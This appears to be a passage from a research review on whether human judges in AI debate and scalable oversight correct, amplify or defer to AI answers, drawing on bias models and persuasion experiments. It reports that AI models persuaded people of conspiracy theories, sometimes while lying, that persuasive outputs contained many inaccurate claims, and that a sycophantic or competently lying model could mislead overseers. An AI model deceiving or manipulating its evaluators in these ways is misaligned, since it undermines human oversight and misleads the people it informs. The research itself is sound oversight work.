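More arguments can correct or amplify a person's prior belief, depending on how often the person misreads them. At q = 0.3, someone who leans the right way also becomes too sure, because they read 72% of the signals as supportive when only 60% are.

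Even with unlimited evidence, a person can end up certain of the wrong answer. With q at 0.3, Rabin and Schrag's formula implies a 23% chance of this for someone who starts with no opinion. The chance is 44% if the first signal is misleading and 9% if it is accurate, because the first signal creates a lean that distorts how the person reads later ones. For someone who is already 88% sure of the wrong answer, the chance is 85%.

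Below the threshold, a person eventually comes to believe the truth, but it can take a very long time. Each signal multiplies the odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so a person who is 88% sure of the wrong answer is five net signals away from being undecided. An unbiased person needs about 25 signals on average to get there, and a person with q at 0.1 needs about 62. A debate lasts a few rounds, so a judge with a mild bias and a strong wrong belief may look immovable in an experiment even though the evidence is slowly changing their mind.

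When the evidence is better, people can be more biased and still reach the truth. The threshold for bias is 1/3 at θ = 0.75 but only 1/11 at θ = 0.55. This gives some support to Irving and colleagues' case for debate. If rebuttals make true arguments easier to tell from false ones, debate raises θ and therefore the threshold, so judges with a moderate bias can still reach the truth.

The model is crude. Two speeches by one debater often rest on the same evidence, so they aren't independent signals. The model also keeps q constant, although Rabin and Schrag think it probably rises with the person's confidence. They note that people might overlook contrary evidence instead of misreading it, and say this would lead to the same kind of result. With θ at 0.6, however, a person who overlooks contrary signals drifts away from the truth only if they miss more than a third of them, which is twice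 the threshold for misreading.

### Backfire is rare

If people misread most of the evidence against their beliefs, arguing with them should make them more certain. Political scientists call this backfire or backlash, and for some years it seemed well established. In 2010, Nyhan and Reifler found it in experiments with mock news articles that corrected false claims, including one about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Wood and Porter later ran 36 versions of the same design on a range of issues, and Guess and Coppock report that only one produced backfire.

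Guess and Coppock ran three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. They recorded people's views, then randomly assigned them to information that favoured one side or the other, or to neutral or mixed information. Of 24 estimated effects on supporters, opponents and moderates, 23 were in the direction of the information, although only 11 were statistically significant. In the minimum-wage experiment, two videos against an increase lowered the minimum wage people wanted by $1.70 an hour among supporters of an increase and by $0.70 among opponents. In the gun-control experiment, evidence against gun control made its supporters less likely to favour stricter laws, even within weeks of the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when feelings were strong.

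The 1979 result replicates. Guess and Coppock repeated the original procedure with 118 people and got very similar ratings of the two studies and the same reported polarisation. They think the design is at fault. Everyone in the original study saw the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group. The students also estimated their own change of opinion, and a supporter who has just criticised an opposing study may say "more in favour" to restate their position. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarisation in the changes that people reported. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured opinions before and after has found it. However, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) describes polarisation as real but infrequent, which is compatible with an average of zero if a few people's views harden while others' soften.

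People do show biased assimilation, in that they rate unwelcome evidence as worse. But they can call a study poor and still move somewhat toward its conclusion, so a judge's low opinion of an argument is weak evidence that the argument had no effect.

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) makes the broader claim that opposed groups respond to information in the same direction and by similar amounts. In one experiment, people read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, in favour of a flat income tax. Among online workers, the article raised support on a seven-point scale by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Ten days later, 80% of the effect remained among Republicans and 58% among Democrats. Both groups moved in the same direction, but Republicans moved about twice as far, so "parallel" overstates the similarity. Coppock also excludes messages about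 which groups hold which views, because those can push people in opposite directions. A debater sends such a message by telling a judge what "most experts" or "most conservatives" think.

This rules out the most extreme version of the confirmation view, but in Rabin and Schrag's model, evidence can amplify prior beliefs without backfire. A person reads a single argument against their belief correctly with probability 1 − q, so on average the argument weakens the belief unless q is above one half. But when the evidence is mixed and θ is 0.6, a stream of it strengthens a wrong belief once q is above one sixth. If q is between one sixth and one half, experiments that show people only one side's case will find ordinary persuasion, while a debate that presents both sides may still strengthen judges' mistaken beliefs.

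Guess and Coppock's experiment on capital punishment partly tests this view, because some people read one report on each side and others read two inconclusive reports. Those who read mixed reports believed more in deterrence than those who read inconclusive ones, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. This was true of both supporters and opponents of capital punishment, so the two camps did not move apart. In both camps, unwelcome reports also shifted beliefs about deterrence more than welcome ones did, which is the opposite of what misreading would produce. These results are encouraging for debate, but the estimates are imprecise enough that the camps could have diverged by almost half a point without the experiment detecting it. Also, people near the end of a scale have little room to move further toward it, which makes welcome evidence look weak.

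Other political scientists raised related objections to the book in Coppock, Mutz and colleagues (2023), *Conversation Among Critics*. Jamie Druckman pointed out that the absence of backfire doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, since Coppock neither measured nor manipulated people's motives. Andrew Little suggested that motivated reasoning may be why opposed groups never converge, because it weakens the effect of evidence without reversing it. John Sides asked whether survey experiments, which make people read things they would normally skip, tell us much about public opinion outside the experiments. This concern applies less to paid evaluators, whose job is to read both sides.

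Most of these experiments also used issues that the researchers chose, and participants may not have cared about them much. *Confronting Core Issues* used counterarguments written by a language model to challenge the political positions that mattered most to each participant. It found polarisation, but only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. Tone may therefore matter as much as content when a judge has strong feelings about the subject.

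### Motive or background belief?

Even when two people's views do move apart, neither is necessarily reasoning badly. Benoît and Dubra argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (2016) that polarisation is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence, and Jern, Chang and Kemp made a similar case in 2014. Unbiased people can move apart because they can disagree about more than the question in front of them.

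Suppose a laboratory reports that surgical masks filter better than cloth ones. One judge thinks the laboratory is honest, so they become more confident in the claim. Another thinks that a maker of surgical masks paid for the test, and would have done so only if cloth masks were good enough to threaten its sales. This second judge puts the probability of such a report at 60% if cloth masks are just as good and 30% if they aren't. By Bayes' rule, the report doubles the odds that cloth masks are just as good. If the judge was 70% sure of that before, they are now 82% sure. The judge may be wrong about who paid, but they applied Bayes' rule correctly.

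Rabin and Schrag credit Lord and colleagues, in the 1979 paper, with distinguishing between reasonable and mistaken ways of using prior beliefs to weigh evidence. It is reasonable to trust a study less because it conflicts with much that you already believe. It is a mistake to then treat your low opinion of the study as fresh support for those beliefs. Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher marking an unclear exam answer. The teacher may reasonably read it in the light of what the student usually knows. But if the teacher then cites the mark as new proof that the student is clever, the teacher has counted the same evidence twice.

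Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued in 2020 that many standard experimental designs cannot separate a political motive from a prior belief, because people on opposite sides of politics differ in both. In the study of numeracy, for example, a numerate opponent of gun control who sees a table that seems to favour it might do the extra calculation out of loyalty, or because the result contradicts what they have read. Someone who only wanted the truth might also check the surprising result and accept the expected one. More numerate people would find more errors that way, so the split between the two sides would widen with numeracy under either explanation.

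A judge's growing confidence in a false belief is amplification whether the judge wanted the belief to be true or had a mistaken theory about who funds laboratories. But the cause affects what might help. Paying judges for accuracy could weaken the influence of what they want to be true, but it would not correct the mistaken theory, which the honest debater would have to rebut.

### Considering the opposite

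Lord, Lepper and Preston tested a remedy in 1984, using the capital-punishment task again. They told some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves, for each study, whether they would have rated it the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. The second instruction reduced the bias more than the first. A plausible reason is that people who already think they are fair see nothing to change when told to be fair, whereas the question about the opposite result gives them something specific to check.

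Debate shows the judge the opposing case, but the judge can still hold that case to a higher standard. In a debate about masks, a judge who dismisses a test because it used only 30 masks should ask whether they would have accepted 30 masks from the other side. An evaluation tool could show judges that question before they give a verdict, with almost no extra effort. The question also works for contested values, because it tests consistency and so needs no answer key. A judge who rejects a mask mandate because it restricts people's freedom can ask whether they accept the same objection to a policy they like.

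The exercise can't help a judge who applies the same standard to both sides but has a false belief about the source. The 1984 experiment also used two studies that were meant to be about equally good. Judges who check AI systems will often face one strong argument and one weak one, and the aim then is to apply the same rules to both, not to give them similar ratings.

### What the view predicts for AI-assisted judges

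If people use arguments to confirm what they believe, judges who begin with an opinion should finish a debate more confident in it, whether it was right or wrong. Few should switch sides, and those who started wrong should be no more likely to switch than those who started right. In the milder version of the view, people only discount unwelcome evidence, so judges who start wrong should move toward the truth, but by less than undecided judges who hear the same debate.

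Varying the number of debate rounds would be a sharper test. If opposing arguments correct beliefs, longer debates should help judges who start with the wrong answer. In Rabin and Schrag's model, longer debates help these judges only if their bias is below the threshold, and otherwise each extra round makes things worse. Researchers could stop debates after two, four and eight rounds and compare how confident these judges are. Each round would need to add new evidence, because a repeated point isn't another signal.

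Undecided judges are also affected, because they form an opinion as soon as they hear the first argument. The model therefore predicts an advantage for whoever speaks first, as Liu and colleagues found with their detective stories. An older experiment by Bruner and Potter, described by Rabin and Schrag, shows how this can happen without any motive. People watched a blurred picture come slowly into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who started with a very blurred picture eventually identified it, compared with more than half of those who started with a clearer one, apparently because the first group had trouble letting go of early guesses. This is also a reason to be cautious about asking judges for a first answer before they see any help, since it gives them a guess to defend.

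Stanovich and West's work on belief bias suggests recruiting able and open-minded judges, but Kahan and colleagues' results suggest that ability makes bias worse on political subjects. An experiment could settle this by measuring what each judge believes about the specific claims to be debated, then giving numerate and less numerate judges the same debates on a neutral subject and a political one.

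Factual help should also change beliefs about facts more than it changes views on policy. In Guess and Coppock's capital-punishment experiment, reading two reports in favour of deterrence rather than two against it raised belief in deterrence by about one point among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty rose by only 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, according to the later *Errata*. The smaller change in support needn't be bias, because someone can oppose executions no matter how well they deter crime.

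Judges will form opinions of the AI, too. In an experiment on financial advice, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found that clients used unclear signals to confirm their first impressions of an adviser. A judge who decides early that an AI is reliable may excuse its later mistakes, and one who decides it is biased may see bias in accurate criticism. The worst case on this view is a single adviser that shares the judge's mistake, as a sycophantic model would. Debate at least gives the judge some contrary arguments, and unless q is 1, the judge will read some of them correctly.

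## The view that evaluators end up adopting the AI's answer

The students in the capital-punishment experiments had firm opinions and no particular reason to think the researchers whose studies they read knew better. An evaluator checking an AI's answer about contract law may have only a weak opinion, or none, and probably thinks the AI knows far more law than they do. On the third view, the evaluator defers because this belief about the AI matters more than any belief about the question.

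Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel out the benefit of involving a human. If raters do always defer, they should end up with the same answer whether they started out right or wrong, and their accuracy should rise and fall with the AI's.

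### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

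*Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and a commission error when they follow a machine's bad advice. Participants in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* made both kinds, overlooking prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and acting on alerts that were clinically wrong. Correct alerts, however, greatly reduced their mistakes. An AI critique could mislead a judge in the same ways, by leaving out a real flaw or describing one that isn't there.

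Judges with automation bias will accept an AI's answer whether or not it matches their own view, whereas judges with confirmation bias will welcome it if it matches and resist it if it doesn't. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that doctors with automation bias stop looking for evidence once the machine gives its guidance, reportedly most of all when it labels a case normal. This is worrying for people who use AI to help monitor AI systems, because nearly all their cases will be normal and the dangerous mistake is to miss an exception.

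Even experts can defer to an AI's wrong answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

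In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave call adopting AI answers with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They gave participants puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tempt people toward a wrong first answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that accuracy fell to about 31% when the chatbot was wrong, and that access to it made people more confident even when its advice was wrong. People who trusted AI more were more likely to go along with it.

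Automation bias and confirmation bias are hard to separate when the belief being confirmed is "this model is usually right". A judge with no initial opinion may defer to the AI's answer and then look for evidence that supports it. That search looks just like the amplification of a prior belief, except that the judge has only just acquired the belief from the AI.

### Two experiments with a model that was usually right

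Recchia and colleagues studied judges who had very little to go on. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer, questioned a language model, and then gave a second probability. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question and were not allowed to look anything up. The researchers had already put every question to the model directly, and gave each person three questions that it had got right and one that it had got wrong. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time. (The paper names both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in its account of this study. Both are now old.)

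Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers.

Evaluators followed the model's right answers more than its wrong ones. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who started out 50% confident in the model's answer would move to 82% in the first case and 69% in the second.

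Of the 192 cases in which the model's original answer was wrong, participants got 72 right, or 38%. But in 20 of those, the model had switched to the correct answer and argued for it. In another 12, participants had misclicked, already knew the answer, asked someone else, or learned nothing useful. That leaves 40 cases, about a fifth of the 192, in which participants oversaw the model successfully, by noticing that it contradicted itself or by working out the answer from information it gave. Recchia and colleagues also doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that lied competently or was consistently mistaken.

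Half of the participants read two AI-written arguments before the conversation, one for each answer, which is close to a one-round debate. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but they did not improve significantly more. When the model was wrong, however, they did significantly better than the others. This last result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated, though Recchia and colleagues point out that Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI judges.

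The people who read both arguments also had a worse Brier score, 0.376 against 0.329. On the scale described earlier, both scores are worse than answering 50% every time, which is hard to believe of people who were right 71% of the time. The paper probably uses the original form of the score, which adds the errors for both answers, doubling the result. Halved, the scores are 0.19 and 0.16. Recchia and colleagues attribute the difference to deference. People who hadn't read both arguments trusted the model more, and because it was usually right, their confidence usually improved their scores, though it would have hurt them with a worse model.

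Seven minutes without outside sources gives people little chance to check an answer, so the second study gave them more time and access to sources. Its 106 participants, freelancers based in the UK, each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then did about 20 minutes of online research and gave a third. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received AI-written research questions to help them check its answer.

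The research questions did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who didn't. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful, which may be why.

Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even among the last 39 participants, who could earn $15 for almost every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. In one question, for example, participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The AI explained each part of the sentence, but the translations differed in only one word. Someone who looked up the word for "funeral" would find that the AI was right about it but be no closer to knowing which translation was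 better.

Another explanation is that the internet is misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, so anyone researching them would tend to go wrong. Ten further people researched the questions without AI help, which is too few to settle the matter. They were right 73% of the time on average, the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points against 4 for people who saw only GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten did better than all 106 assisted participants, and two did worse than almost all of them.

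If each assisted person had had a 74% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 6 points. The actual spread was narrower, which suggests that people were mostly right and wrong on the same questions, as they would be if they were all following one adviser.

### Answering what you know and copying the rest

Recchia and colleagues had expected people with AI help to beat the AI alone, because an earlier experiment had found that they did. In that experiment, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people question an unreliable chatbot while answering two sets of four-option questions. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects. The other came from QuALITY, a reading test about stories of around 5,000 words,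 and people had five minutes to answer each of its questions.

People with the chatbot did much better than people alone, and about 10 points better than the model's best results by itself, which were 66% and 67% on the two tasks. The researchers considered this encouraging for scalable oversight, but not proof that the method would work on stronger systems. The experiment was small. Each task had five participants, and the researchers counted only four because they excluded the best performer, who in both cases beat the model without help. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, so people could learn when to trust the chatbot.

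Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. People may have answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot on the rest, which takes no skill at judging the AI's arguments. As a rough estimate, people who scored 57% alone may have known 43% of the answers and guessed the others, since a guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time. If they had instead copied the chatbot on the questions they didn't know, and it was right on 57% of those, they would have scored 76%.

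| Task | Person alone | Chatbot asked directly | Person with chatbot | Predicted if people answer what they know and copy the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 57% | 75% | 76% |
| QuALITY | 49% | 59% | 77% | 72% |

The prediction for MMLU is very close to the actual result. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people can tell what they know and that the chatbot does as well on the questions they don't know as on the rest. But the calculation shows that people can gain this much without really scrutinizing the AI. For QuALITY the prediction is about 5 points too low, possibly because people could ask the chatbot for a quotation and then find it in the story.

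The evidence from the reanalysis itself is weaker. On MMLU, people sent the chatbot 4.5 messages on average when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and a second dataset showed a larger gap. QuALITY showed no such pattern. The gaps fit the idea that people who questioned the chatbot at length gained little from it. But people also ask more about hard questions, so wrong answers could follow longer conversations even if every message helped.

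If people did use this strategy, their advantage would shrink as models improved. Under the same assumptions, someone who knows a share k of the answers beats a model of accuracy a by:

advantage over the model = k × (1 − a)

With k at 43%, the advantage falls from 18 points when the model is right 57% of the time to 2 points when it is right 95% of the time. Even 2 points is optimistic, because a better model will probably know most of what the person knows, leaving the person little to add.

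### When deference makes sense

Deferring to the AI can be reasonable. If a judge knows only that a model is right 75% of the time on two-option questions, the odds that its answer is correct are 3 to 1. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by 3.8 on average, so they trusted it only slightly more than its record justified. When a judge who is right 55% of the time disagrees with this model, and their errors are unrelated, the model is right about 71% of the time.

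This argument depends on AI having a track record on the kind of question being judged, and AI has no such record on contested value questions. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. A judge who is used to trusting a model on facts may still trust it on values without grounds for doing so.

There is also good evidence that people often don't defer to AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When they disagreed with an AI that was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. These rates are the relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance described earlier. Always deferring would have produced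 100% and 0%, so people in these datasets were closer to never deferring.

People's beliefs about an adviser help explain when they take its advice. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave people identical advice but told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from humans. On three tasks, including dating paintings, most participants thought an AI would do better than the average person, and they changed their answers more often when told the advice came from an AI. On spotting sarcasm, 80% thought people would do better, and advice labelled as human had more influence. Participants' confidence in their first answers also affected how they responded to the advice, so their own beliefs still had some influence.

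The third view therefore seems right mainly about judges who know little about the subject themselves. Recchia and colleagues' participants began near chance on difficult subjects and faced a fluent model that could explain its answers. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets could usually do the task to some extent, and the AI gave no explanation in the main comparison. The radiologists deferred despite their expertise, so the pattern may not always hold, but they had just seen the system get ten cases right in a row. Scalable oversight has to deal with the same conditions that encourage deference.

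### Collecting judgements separately

If seeing the AI's answer is the problem, one remedy is to hide it. Berger and colleagues simulated a method that does this, called the hybrid confirmation tree, by recombining judgements that people had already made. A person and an AI judge the same case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. Otherwise a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's advice.

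The tree beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), found that the tree was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote among people and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

However, the tree was worse than ordinary advice at catching the AI's mistakes. It scored 10.4 points higher when the AI was right, but 11.9 points lower when the AI was wrong. In those cases, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, probably because a case that misleads an AI often misleads people too. The tree did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. This trade-off is fine for a clinic that wants more correct diagnoses, but not for an overseer whose job is to find the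 AI's errors. The overseer might do better to investigate every disagreement instead of settling it by a vote.

The tree also requires fairly capable people. It overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it, so it beats the AI alone only if two people are more likely to be right together against a wrong AI than to be wrong together against a right one. If each person's accuracy is h, the AI's is a, and their errors are independent, this means:

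h / (1 − h) > √(a / (1 − a))

| AI's accuracy | Accuracy each person needs for the tree to beat the AI |
|---|---|
| 75% | 63% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 99% | 91% |

The tree would be right only 67% of the time if people were right 55% of the time, as in Recchia and colleagues' first study, and the AI were right 75% of the time. Participants in that study reached 71% by talking to the model. Keeping judgements separate prevents people from deferring to the AI, but it doesn't give them knowledge they lack.

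Jain and colleagues also combined separate judgements, but asked people only about cases where the AI was unsure. Their AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. On the 280 where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority view among human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdict for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, raised it further, to 91.3%. Raters who saw the verdict with its reasoning did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Showing raters an argument for each verdict removed that harm but did not improve accuracy, perhaps because they ignored both arguments.

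In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found almost no gain from combining human and AI answers on a wider range of questions, from difficult science to spotting deception. Combining human answers with those of GPT-5-mini gave 69.3% accuracy, against 68.9% for the model alone. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect way of choosing between them would have added only about 9 points. The model's confidence was a poor guide to when people should take over, and no guide on the deception tasks. In a separate test on the questions where the model was least sure, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant.

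Separate judgements also depend on people not knowing what the AI would say, and sometimes they can guess. Recchia and colleagues call this "implicit consultancy". For example, an evaluator may have to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it says it shares human goals, so they already know its answer. If they also know that the model is right about almost everything else, they may be inclined to believe it before any debate or critique begins.

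## How people respond to an AI that opposes or supports their belief

Believers in a conspiracy theory are a harder test of whether an AI can change someone's mind than evaluators who know little about a subject. Believers have more to lose by deferring to an AI, and they often know a lot of supposed evidence for the theory.

### Strong beliefs can move

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. They rated their belief from 0 to 100, exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, and rated it again. The researchers gave the model each person's reasons and told it to argue against them. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

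In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and the effect had not measurably faded after two months. In the second, belief fell by 12.3 points more than in the control group. Across both experiments, the effect was smaller among people who called the theory extremely important to how they saw the world, but their belief still fell by 5.8 points.

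Those figures come from the original paper. The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern because the researchers had found inconsistencies in their dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and still report a reduction of about 20%.

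The most committed believers shifted less than others, but they did shift. If people turned every argument into support for what they already believed, these believers would have stayed put or become more certain. Their smaller shift fits the milder view that people only discount unwelcome evidence. But Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found the reverse pattern among 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Those who denied the result most strongly changed the most. The two findings may be compatible, because a belief can be strong without being important to the person who holds it, and people near the top of a scale have more room to move down.

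Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method when there was much less evidence to argue with. They ran it within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and of the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Both times, belief fell by about 7 points more than in the control group, with no reliable difference between Republicans and Democrats. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI used fewer facts and more often pointed out how little anyone knew. People's trust in the official explanation did not rise, which seems reasonable because there hardly was one.

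In both experiments, the conversation worked better than a list of the known facts, by about 6 points, so answering a person's own reasons seems to help. Costello and colleagues still describe facts as the key ingredient, citing *Just the facts*, which compared eight versions of the conversation. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the method still worked when people thought they were talking to a human. This is evidence against the idea that people were simply trusting a machine, but they might defer to a human expert just as readily.

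These results fit correction and deference equally well, because the AI always argued against the conspiracy theory.

### The same models can persuade people of falsehoods

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could strengthen or weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory, and in most versions they allowed it to lie. In the first three experiments, a fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false. The table shows how far the AI moved people's belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

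| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first experiment, average belief started at 55. It ended at about 69 when the AI argued for the theory and 43 when it argued against, so the average ended on the side of the midpoint that the AI had been told to defend. This is strong evidence of deference among undecided people, but weaker evidence about committed believers, whom the researchers deliberately excluded.

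Arguing for the truth gave the AI some advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the conspiracy theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In a test of GPT-5.2, the model mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, and people assigned to hear it promote one ended up believing it 14 points less.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its power to mislead by about two-thirds, partly because it declined to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations and often ended up arguing against it. But even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, an AI arguing for the theory raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. It could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context. An evaluator who checked each claim separately would have found little wrong.

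After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI had deceived them, and a second AI conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its original level. This result is encouraging for debate, although judges in a debate don't have a trustworthy third party telling them which AI lied.

People who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further in both directions, which also suggests deference. Frequent users of AI shifted less. Political identity was not reliably associated with how far people shifted. This is some evidence against explanations based on political motives, although many of the theories were not about party politics.

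### More persuasive political arguments were often less accurate

The largest set of experiments is in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the AI argued for a side the researchers had chosen. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

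The average effect was 9.4 percentage points. Talking to GPT-4o moved people about 10 points, while reading a 200-word message it had written moved them about 7. After a month, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4. The effect faded much less in the conspiracy experiments, but those differed in subject, model and country.

People who initially disagreed with the AI's position moved 15.2 points towards it, which was more than average. This is hard to reconcile with a strong tendency to confirm prior beliefs, though people who already agreed had less room to move. The shift also isn't evidence that the AI corrected people's beliefs, because the AI argued for whichever side it was given and most of the questions were partly about values.

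The researchers also tried to make the models more persuasive. In one method, they trained a version of GPT-4o on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, another model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method raised the persuasiveness of open-source models by 2.3 points and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

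Telling a model to fill its arguments with facts and evidence persuaded people more than telling it to use stories or moral appeals, but it also led to more errors. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that an AI using the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

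The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion, and counting the false ones did not improve the prediction. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. They are still a problem for evaluators, because they did not put people off much. Irving and colleagues' hope that lies are harder to defend depends on someone pointing them out, which nobody did in this study.

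Giving the model details such as a participant's age, politics and initial opinion increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point on average, so an AI doesn't need to know an evaluator well to influence them.

### An AI that seems to be on the other side

A person may agree with every fact an AI gives and still suspect its motives. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how such suspicion affects persuasion among 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on one of six questions, such as whether rent control is beneficial or whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Over three rounds of messages, ChatGPT tried to persuade each participant of the economists' view while staying truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger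 version of this message also suggested that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had ties to that party, and showed him with one of its politicians.

Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a message and by 0.86 points with the stronger message, a 28% smaller drop (95% interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who fully reversed their view was 34% without a message and 22% with the stronger one. A message that mentioned bias without saying which side it favoured had a weaker effect than either partisan message.

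The true loss of persuasion may be larger than 28%. Participants were selected for holding the misconception fairly firmly, so some would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without talking to ChatGPT. Everyone talked to it, so the experiment couldn't measure that shift separately. If the shift accounted for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, the message removed about a third of the real effect.

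People who read the stronger message wrote more and argued back more. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning better than disengagement. The response resembles how Taber and Lodge's participants attacked arguments they disliked. But someone who only wants the truth also has good reason to question an adviser more closely after hearing that it is biased. The effect was no stronger among committed partisans or people who most disliked the other party, though one might expect it to be if loyalty were the main cause.

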